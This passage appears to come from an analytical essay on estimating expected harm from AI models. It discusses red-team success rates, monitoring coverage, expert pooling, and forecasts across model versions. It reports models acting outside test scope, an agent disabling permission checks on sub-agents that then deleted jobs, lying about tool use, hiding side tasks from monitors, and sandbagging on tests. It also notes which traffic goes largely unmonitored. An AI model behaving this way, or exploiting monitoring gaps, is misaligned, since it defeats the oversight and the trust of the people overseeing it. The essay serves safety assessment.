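Most of this evidence comes from small models that give short answers. Angell and colleagues provide formulas for applying importance sampling to longer conversations and to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, but they did not test either because of the computation required. Yang and colleagues say their work was motivated by agents that might delete a database, but they tested GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. The agent in the grid experiment was a small network that could see the whole grid, including the traps.

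*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) included two recent commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' answers, not their internal workings. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the longest answers, changes them slightly to find prompts that produce even longer ones, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts at each stage pass the next of four rising length limits, the probability that a random prompt passes all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A tester can estimate this with hundreds of prompts instead of tens of thousands.

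The failure was an extremely long answer that wastes computing time, which is easy to measure but not very dangerous. The prompts were also artificial, because the method turns random numbers into strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, has had the most realistic test on reasoning models. Williams and colleagues found that its predicted failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

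This failure was common enough to measure without extrapolation. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences are a particular problem when testing agents, because their actions depend on files, websites and databases that the test has to imitate. Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the imitation had been perfect. A straight-line forecast or an importance-sampling estimate that relied on the same imperfect environment would have the same error and could add more.

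Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation to importance sampling. A chatbot that writes a harmful answer for a researcher does little damage, but an agent altered to try hard to break into other computers would need very reliable containment.

### The probability of an output and the harm it does

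Nearly all of these methods estimate the probability of a particular bad output. This helps estimate pₖ in the formula for expected harm, but not sₖ, the mean severity. The judge in an importance-sampling test marks each answer as harmful or not, so a mildly unpleasant answer and a usable plan for an attack both count as 1.

There are partial exceptions. In the grid experiment, the risk score was the reward the agent could expect to lose through its mistakes, so it forecast the size of a loss. Eshra and colleagues estimate the chance that an answer exceeds any chosen length, and a tester could in principle do the same for money lost. But the loss from an agent's action is usually harder to measure than the length of an answer. If severity is heavy-tailed, the largest losses are also the hardest to learn about from a test.

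## How should red-team results, ordinary evaluations and expert estimates be combined?

Each estimate should be weighted by how often the situations it covers occur in real use. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 20% of the time and make up one in 100,000 queries, while ordinary queries fail once in a million. Attacks then cause two failures per million queries (0.2 × 0.00001) and ordinary use causes about one, so the combined rate is about three in a million. The plain average of the two rates is 10%, which is more than 30,000 times too high because it treats half of all queries as attacks.

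### Weighting by exposure

The general formula for the failure rate is

p = Σⱼ wⱼ × pⱼ

Here j runs over the sources of queries, such as attackers and ordinary users, wⱼ is the share of all queries from source j, and pⱼ is the failure rate on those queries. The shares add up to 1. Red-teaming can estimate the failure rate for attacks and an ordinary evaluation can estimate it for all other queries, but neither estimates the shares.

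Estimating expected harm also requires a separate severity estimate for each source of failure, because attackers usually try to cause more harm than an accident would. If an ordinary failure in the example costs $100 and a successful attack costs $10,000, attacks cause two thirds of the failures but 99.5% of the harm.

Real figures can be even further apart. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The model had a hacking task, open internet access and no cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's scan of 481 million internal transcripts found only the four incidents of unauthorised access described earlier, or one per 120 million transcripts.

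Averaging these two rates gives about 10%, and pooling the counts gives one in 37 million. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use. The 481 million transcripts came from training, testing and other internal work, and in most of them the model probably had no internet access, so this failure could hardly occur. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and counting only those gives a rate of one in 2.3 million. To turn any of these figures into a rate for customers, a developer would need to know how often customers give the model a similar task with similar access.

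Failures that monitoring finds need weights too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of that name, the company's fuller monitor of internal traffic reads 25% of potentially impactful actions in common coding tools, 0.2% of other programmed use that involves tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. If it found three failures in the coding traffic and one in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, the best estimate of the total would be 3 / 0.25 + 1 / 0.002 = 512. A single observed case accounts for 500 of those 512 failures, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

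### Unknown numbers of attackers

The share of queries that are attacks is usually the hardest weight to estimate. If 20% of attacks succeed and one in a million ordinary queries causes a failure, the combined failure rate depends heavily on that share.

| Attacks as a share of queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 201 |

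A developer can estimate the share of queries that are attacks by counting those it recognises, but a clever attack may look like an ordinary query, so the estimate will tend to be too low. The share also changes, because people attack a model more when it gains access to something worth stealing, and one published trick can raise both the number of attacks and their success rate within days. It makes sense to report results for several plausible shares instead of a single figure.

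Attackers can also try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker gives results for 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They got past the safeguards 157,308 times, or with 2.8% of messages, but 26% of the people succeeded at least once.

Which percentage is more useful depends on the harm. If people are trying to get a chatbot to write insults, each success does about as much harm as the last, so the rate per message works well. If they want instructions for a chemical weapon, the first complete answer may do nearly all the harm. Expected harm is then the number of attackers, times the chance that each one ever succeeds, times the harm from success. If each attempt has an independent chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

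1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, the chances of at least one success would be 51% and 95%, so the fourfold difference would shrink to less than twofold. Over 500, both chances would be close to 100%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who has found a working trick can reuse it and an unskilled one may fail repeatedly. This fits the competition results, in which participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average but about three quarters of participants never succeeded. An assessor would therefore do better to measure success per attacker directly than to calculate it from the success rate per message.

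### What a safety index measures

Public indexes often combine different tests into one number. The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1 (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index uses five evaluations, four of them public. The firm developed the fifth to check whether a model still refuses when people use common attack techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

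A score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones is a reasonable way to reward models that are both careful and useful, but it isn't a failure rate. If refusals count double, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones gets (2 × 99 + 80) / 3, or 92.7. A model that refuses 90% and answers 98% also gets 92.7, although it complies with harmful requests ten times as often. The weights reflect how much the score's designers care about each kind of mistake, not how often each kind of request arrives.

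Artificial Analysis deliberately started its index with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, and left out areas like privacy and manipulation, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services, and open models without added safety filters, as a motivated attacker might use them. A business that runs an open model behind a good filter could therefore get a much better result than the index suggests. A rise in the index from one version to the next is decent evidence of better refusals, but it does not show whether expected harm fell.

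Gray Swan publishes separate results for its 17 benchmarks, so readers can choose their own weights. It reports a break rate of 2.9% on biological misuse and a cheating rate of 0.8% on ordinary agent tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 6.2% and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. A company that uses agents only to write billing software should give the cheating rate a lot of weight and biological misuse very little.

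Even a single benchmark score can average over situations with very different failure rates. The cheating rate is the mean over 25 scenarios, and a mean of 8% could come from a model that cheats 8% of the time in each scenario or from one that always cheats in two and never in the rest. In the second case, the rate for a particular customer could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of their work resembles those two scenarios.

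### Averaging expert probabilities

When tests can't measure a failure rate, assessors often ask experts for estimates, which may differ by orders of magnitude. For example, three experts might put the chance that a task ends in a serious failure costing $100,000 at one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million.

| Way of combining the answers | Combined probability | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|
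| Arithmetic mean (the sum divided by 3) | 0.0034 | $337 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | 0.0001 | $10 |

The arithmetic mean is about 34 times the geometric mean. It is the right choice for expected harm if each answer could be the true rate and exactly one of them is. With vᵢ as the probability that expert i is right and pᵢ as that expert's answer, the chance of a failure is

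p = Σᵢ vᵢ × pᵢ

If all three experts are equally likely to be right, the expected cost is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. An insurer who charged $10 to cover the task would lose money on average, because there is a one-in-three chance that the true expected cost is $1,000.

About 99% of the arithmetic mean comes from the most pessimistic expert, so a careless answer or misplaced decimal point from that person can badly distort the estimate. The result therefore depends mainly on how far the assessor trusts that expert. If the assessor gives the pessimist only a 5% chance of being right and divides the rest equally between the other two, the combined probability falls from 0.0034 to 0.00055.

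The case for geometric pooling assumes a different reason for expert disagreement. All three experts may be estimating the same quantity from similar evidence, with errors that multiply or divide the true value by some factor. Errors in opposite directions then cancel on a logarithmic scale, so the geometric mean is a better guess at the true value. It is also less affected by one extreme answer.

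Another advantage of geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether we combine opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts put the odds of an event at 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000, and then learn something that is 1,000 times as likely if the event is going to happen than if it is not. Their odds become 10 to 1 and 1 to 10. The geometric mean of the odds is 1 to 1, or 50%, in either order. With arithmetic means of the probabilities, combining first gives 83% and updating first gives 50%. This difference disappears if the assessor also gives more weight to the expert whose estimate made the new evidence less surprising, so it is not necessarily a serious defect in the arithmetic mean.

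One weakness of the geometric mean for rare disasters is that a single expert's estimate of zero makes the result zero, whatever the other experts say. It also gives only a central estimate, while expected harm depends on the whole range of possible values. If an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the geometric mean is correct, a 25% chance that the true rate is ten times higher and a 25% chance that it is ten times lower, the average rate is about three times the geometric mean.

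Test results can help decide between the experts. After 1,000 representative tasks without a serious failure, the expert who said one in 100 is almost certainly wrong, because at that rate the chance of a clean result is only about four in 100,000. The chance is 90% at the second expert's rate of one in 10,000, and 99.9% at the optimist's rate. Multiplying each expert's starting weight by the corresponding chance and rescaling the weights gives a combined failure probability of about 0.00005 per task, which reduces expected harm from $337 per task to about $5.

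This method is probably the best way to combine expert judgement with ordinary evaluations when failures are common enough for tests to matter. It can't settle a disagreement between experts who put the failure rate at one in a billion and one in a trillion, because both would expect any feasible test to find no failures. In such cases the arithmetic mean of their estimates seems the safer default for expected harm, as long as someone examines the reasons behind the highest estimate. If three experts have all read the same analysis, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

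### The MIT FutureTech survey

MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a Delphi survey, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. For each of 24 AI risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They assumed that organisations and governments would add no new measures against the risks. The survey also defines a scenario in which both make practical, cost-effective efforts. The published chart gives the arithmetic mean of the experts' points, with each expert weighted equally.

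The levels run from negligible to catastrophic, and each covers a wide range. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion and up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion or more than a million deaths. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fall in neither of the top two levels. Because the levels are defined in deaths and dollars and the top one has no upper limit, they are better suited to estimating expected harm than a bounded point scale.

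An invented set of answers illustrates how to make the conversion. Suppose the average for one risk is 40 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 20 on substantial, 9 on severe and 1 on catastrophic. If a typical substantial harm costs $10 million, a severe one $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, expected harm over the five years is

0.20 × $10 million + 0.09 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $1 trillion ≈ $10.1 billion

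The single point assigned to the catastrophic level accounts for 99% of the total, and the two lowest levels add almost nothing. If the typical catastrophe cost $100 billion, the total would be about $1.1 billion, and if it cost $10 trillion, the total would be about $100 billion. In the survey, experts estimate how likely the top level is but not how bad it would be on average, so a hundredfold uncertainty remains even if their points are exactly right.

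Dividing up 100 points is also a clumsy way to express small probabilities. If one of 20 experts puts a single point on catastrophe and the others put none, the average is 0.05 points, or one in 2,000. But if the other 19 each thought the chance was 0.4% and rounded it down to zero, the average for all 20 should have been 0.43 points, almost nine times as high. The geometric mean of the recorded points would be zero whether or not the experts had rounded. Asking them for odds, such as one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, would avoid the rounding.

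The survey covers worldwide harm from all AI systems. It can help an assessor notice a risk that developers' tests leave out, or check whether a developer's figures are wildly different from those of other experts. To apply it to one model version, an assessor would have to decide what share of the harm that version accounts for, and the survey gives no basis for that.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

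A calculated probability is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) developed this argument in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main example. They split the probability of a disaster into two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

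Published scientific work contains serious errors far more often than once in a billion papers. When researchers estimate the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, most of the remaining risk may therefore come from the possibility that their analysis is wrong.

If version B's developer calculates that it causes a $10 billion catastrophe once in 20 billion tasks, that risk contributes about $0.50 per task to the expected harm. If a careful reader sees a 1% chance that the calculation is seriously flawed and the rate is actually one in 10 million, that possibility adds $10 per task. Making the model twice as safe according to the same calculation would lower the total by only about 2%, while an independent check that halved the chance of a flaw would lower it by almost half.

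The weak point of this argument is its estimate of the probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely, and an assessor who picks a high enough probability can make anything look unacceptable. Ideally, the assessor should use the probability they would have assigned without the analysis. For a particle collider, that might still be extremely low, since similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Assessors have much less experience to draw on for a new AI model with access to important systems.

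For example, the post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how, from May 2025 until April 2026, traffic from the contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers ran without the filters that guard against biological weapons. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but Mowshowitz notes that it retroactively changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The February assessment had relied on a safeguard that was missing for part of the traffic, and more precision elsewhere in the assessment would not have fixed that.

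### Anthropic's breakdown of expected harm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines tests, monitoring and judgement in a sum much like the formula for H. It defines the risk from misalignment as the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations cause after safeguards have done their work. Roughly speaking, a computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable, fully informed person would find it unethical, illegal or contrary to the values Anthropic intends. The sum is

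R = R_known + R_pervasive + R_context + R_other + R_engineered

R_known comes from kinds of misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exist. R_pervasive comes from unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of inputs, and R_context comes from unknown misalignment that appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. Each of these three terms covers the same eight routes to disaster, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and copying the model's weights to outside computers. R_other covers any other route, and R_engineered covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose.

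Each of the first three terms is a product of three factors:

R = (probability that the misalignment occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic rates the factors in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because it has already occurred | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
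| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, in one rating with the harm | Low, in one rating with the probability | Low |

Data, including incidents and test transcripts, support the high probability given to known misalignment, but the low estimate of its harm depends more on judgement. Anthropic observed models overstepping limits to finish their tasks and concluded that this behaviour was unlikely to lead to catastrophe. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's test, in which Mythos 5 showed some of the most worrying behaviour seen in a Claude model.

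To estimate how likely pervasive misalignment is, Anthropic relies on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone and "very unlikely" overall. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, but much of the evidence here depends on the same assumption, that the models are not good at hiding what they do.

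Anthropic makes that assumption its first claim and supports it with tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without leaving traces and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong hidden abilities might also recognise the tests and hold back. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did. An assessor could therefore treat the whole argument as one analysis that might be flawed, instead of multiplying the probabilities that each claim fails as if they were independent.

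Tests can partly measure the fraction of harm that safeguards prevent. In Anthropic's tests of its monitoring, as summarised by Mowshowitz, a second stage of filtering reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real alarms. Staff then review about 50 suspicious cases a week by hand.

Anthropic argues that a model would have to make many attempts to cause a reversible catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of detection, a model that makes ten attempts goes undetected about 6% of the time. If the chance is 0.2%, it goes undetected 82% of the time even after 100 attempts. The argument may therefore work well for coding agents but poorly for lightly sampled traffic. It also fails if a model can work out which traffic is unmonitored, or if one attempt can do irreversible damage.

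Some activity had no monitoring at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

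Mowshowitz accepts the sum as true by definition but doubts that it helps much, since nobody knows how to measure most of its parts. He objects to the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment existed, it would already have escaped every test and monitor, so the safeguards would probably fail against it too. This objection is good because the failures aren't independent, which is also why testers can't simply multiply the failure rates of a model and its monitor. If safeguards stop 80% of harm in general but only 10% of the harm from misalignment that testing missed, using the general figure underestimates the remaining harm from that misalignment by a factor of 4.5.

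He also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, because the narrow context might be situations that the model confidently classifies as not a test. Such misalignment would be rare in tests and common in deployment. The rating for R_other is perhaps the weakest part of the sum. Anthropic argues that its eight routes are sufficient, but it designed its safeguards with those routes in mind, so its success against them is weak evidence about unlisted routes.

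Outside opinions are hard to combine with Anthropic's own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. Its reviewers, who had extensive access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On misalignment, Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" where Anthropic chose "low". Verbal ratings like these can't be averaged unless each label is given a numerical range, even a rough one such as one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 a year.

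## How far does evidence about one version apply to the next?

An old version's record is a reasonable guide to how often its successor will have common, familiar failures, as long as people use both in much the same way. The record is less useful for predicting rare, severe failures, and is in fact a poor guide to them, because a single new kind of failure can cause more harm than all the failures it contains. Developers still rely on old evidence because they have to decide whether to release the new version before it has much of a record of its own.

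### The continuity argument

The usual argument for applying evidence about old versions to a new one is that the developer trained them in much the same way and the old ones were widely used without a disaster. Anthropic calls this a continuity argument in its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, the model it rated as better behaved but riskier than its predecessors. The argument concerns one danger, a model that consistently pursues harmful goals and hides them. Anthropic believes that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were too bad at concealment to hide such goals during heavy use, so somebody would have noticed warning signs. Because nobody did, the company infers that its training tends to produce models without such goals, and that a new model from similar training probably lacks them too.

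Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. The argument had some experimental support, since Anthropic's researchers had found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce a subtly misaligned model. But they had run those experiments on versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model.

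The argument will probably be weaker still for Mythos Preview's successors. A clean record is reassuring only if a bad model would have been caught misbehaving, and Mythos Preview is somewhat better than earlier models at hiding what it does. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also accepts that tampered training data could change a model's behaviour abruptly, and that a model could in principle behave well for months because the consequences of being caught would be too serious.

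Evidence did not carry over well even within the development of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff saw the model take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks only after they had started using it internally. Monitoring during training had picked up loosely similar behaviour, but nobody knew how it would translate to real work, and Anthropic admits that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Anthropic also warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of the final stages of training, so its assessment of Mythos Preview doesn't automatically extend to similar later models.

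A clean record is evidence only about the situations the model has encountered. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the problem, although the company's monitoring could detect the bugs. Anthropic notes that its staff's current use of models would not trigger this behaviour. Such a model could therefore build up a clean record and then start causing harm when someone gave it a new tool with that kind of memory.

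### What one new kind of failure adds

Suppose an old version has completed 10 billion tasks without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its catastrophe rate is three in 10 billion. An assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the new version has a new kind of catastrophic failure, which would occur once in a million tasks. This possibility adds

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸

to the expected failure rate. That is one in 100 million, more than 30 times the old version's upper limit. Another 10 billion clean tasks from the old version would not reduce it, because the old version never had this way of failing.

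If the new failure costs $10 billion, like the catastrophes in the example of versions A and B, it adds $100 per task to expected harm, compared with B's total of $0.53. If it costs only $100,000, it adds $0.001.

Testing the new version helps if the tests can trigger the failure. A version with this failure would have a 37% chance of passing a million tests, so a million clean tests lower the assessor's probability that the new version has it from 1% to about 0.37%, and the added harm to $37 per task. About 5.3 million clean tests would be needed to bring the added harm below $0.50 per task.

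The 1% is a judgement based on little data. OpenAI made three upgrades between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misalignment that appeared in ChatGPT over that time. This was calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. One in three is much higher than 1%, but calculator hacking was common and fairly harmless, so an assessor can't infer from it how often an upgrade brings a catastrophic failure.

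### Software replaced by a version thought to be better

Safety engineers have the same problem when they replace the software that shuts down a reactor. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how far the old system's record supports claims about its replacement. Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

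The researchers reduce the comparison to one number, c, the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one. If the assessor knows that the old failure rate is p_A, the expected failure rate of the new system is at most

c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1

If an assessor believes with probability c that the new system is no worse than the old one, the most pessimistic assumption is that it is exactly as bad when that belief is true and fails every time when it is false. If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and c is 90%, the upper limit on the new system's probability of failure per demand is about 10%, a hundred times the old rate.

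Clean tests of the new system soon correct this extreme pessimism. In one of the paper's examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The limit starts at 11%, drops to 0.5% after ten clean tests and reaches 0.104% after a thousand. It never goes below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the old system may fail once in 1,000 demands and the new one may be no better.

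To get below that floor, the assessor needs to believe that the old system's failure rate may be much lower than one in 1,000. For example, if the assessor believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the limit down to 0.0037%. Such a belief can be reasonable for a small program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to justify for a large language model.

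An assessor can apply the same method to version A, whose catastrophes cost $10 billion and occur once in a trillion tasks. The table shows the highest expected harm from catastrophes that the assessor would have to allow for in version A's replacement.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Limit before testing, per task | Limit after a million clean tests, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1 billion | $390 |
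| 99% | $100 million | $37 |
| 99.99% | $1 million | $0.38 |
| Certain | $0.01 | $0.01 |

The $37 in the second row matches the earlier example of a 1% chance of a new failure. After a million clean tests, the most harmful remaining possibility is a failure rate of about one in a million, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests and a much lower one would do less damage. To get the limit below a dollar, the assessor must be about 99.97% sure that the new version is no worse, and probably no one has grounds for that much confidence about a new AI model.

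Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious shortcut can underestimate the new system's failure rate. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about its failure rate, then update them on the new system's test results. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000 and the new one passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut gives the new system an expected rate of about 9 in a million, but the expected rate could be as high as about 26 in a million under the same beliefs. The shortcut leaves out the possibility that the old system was bad and the new one is only just good enough to pass the tests.

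All of this assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment. The same mathematics applies when one system moves to a new environment. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4. Engineers wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the unit. With AI models, the system and its environment often change together, because people give a more capable version harder tasks and more access. The assessor's confidence then has to cover both changes.

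### Replaying old conversations through the new version

A developer can test the new version on conversations that users had with the old one, rather than assume that the two will behave alike. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the old version, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new version write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new version is released, the same grader checks its real replies.

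The researchers tried this on four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mostly concern ordinary chat. They fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after that release. They made the other forecasts in hindsight.

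The simulation got the direction of large changes right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. That is only 13 cases, and including smaller changes narrowed the gap to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts.

A much simpler forecast, that every rate for GPT-5.4 would be the same as for GPT-5.2, was harder to beat. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20, on the measure chosen in advance, was slightly worse. These four categories show how mixed the results were.

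| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In nine of the 20 categories, the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the old rate was usually a better forecast than the simulation. This is fairly good evidence that rates of common failures stay similar from one version to the next. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories with larger changes. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change a lot, so it can't rely on the simulation only in those.

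The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the problem tripled.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a version is in use. In the median category, they varied more from week to week under a single version than between one version and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions and settings after release. Comparing one week of an old version with one week of its successor can therefore suggest a trend that the new model did not cause.

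OpenAI can measure a known kind of misbehaviour at rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages, but noticing an unknown kind takes more cases. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations, which lets them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000. The only real check on that assumption is the case of calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1 came out.

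Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a model can handle them. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do or access, which is when failures are most likely to become more severe.

To replay an agent's work, testers have to simulate the files and websites it used, because letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had no extra information, a judge comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to network services,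 the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it were guessing.

### The same test with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of older models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting misbehaviour rates were on average within a factor of about three of those in real use, surprisingly close for data two to three years old. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do this.

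The method's errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the other kinds. These six include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains little that resembles the work people now give to agents.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat conversations. They compared this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as making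 things up or refusing the wrong requests. If the second explanation is right, steady improvement in such scores from version to version would be weak evidence about severe failures.

### Patching what the tests find

Suppose a version has 100 equally common ways of failing and the developer's tests detect 20 of them. The developer fixes those 20 and runs the same tests on the next version. The tests now find no failures, but the failure rate in real use has fallen by only 20%. The fixes are useful, but the tests no longer fairly sample the remaining failures.

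A new model can score better on prompts that an earlier model failed even if nobody has fixed anything. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, at random. A tester collects the 100 or so prompts it failed and tries them on an identical model, which fails on about ten. The second model therefore appears to fail a tenth as often. Any set of prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them has some of this bias.

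OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are such a set, and their scores sometimes improved far more than real behaviour did. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of hateful replies on the set fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, a factor of almost eight, while the rate in real traffic fell by a factor of about two. Disallowed sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the set but rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies in real use. (The simulation got the direction of that change wrong too.)

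Patching can't fully explain why the set seems to be a poor guide, because the set has also made new versions look worse than they were. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of replies on the set that helped with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell by almost half.

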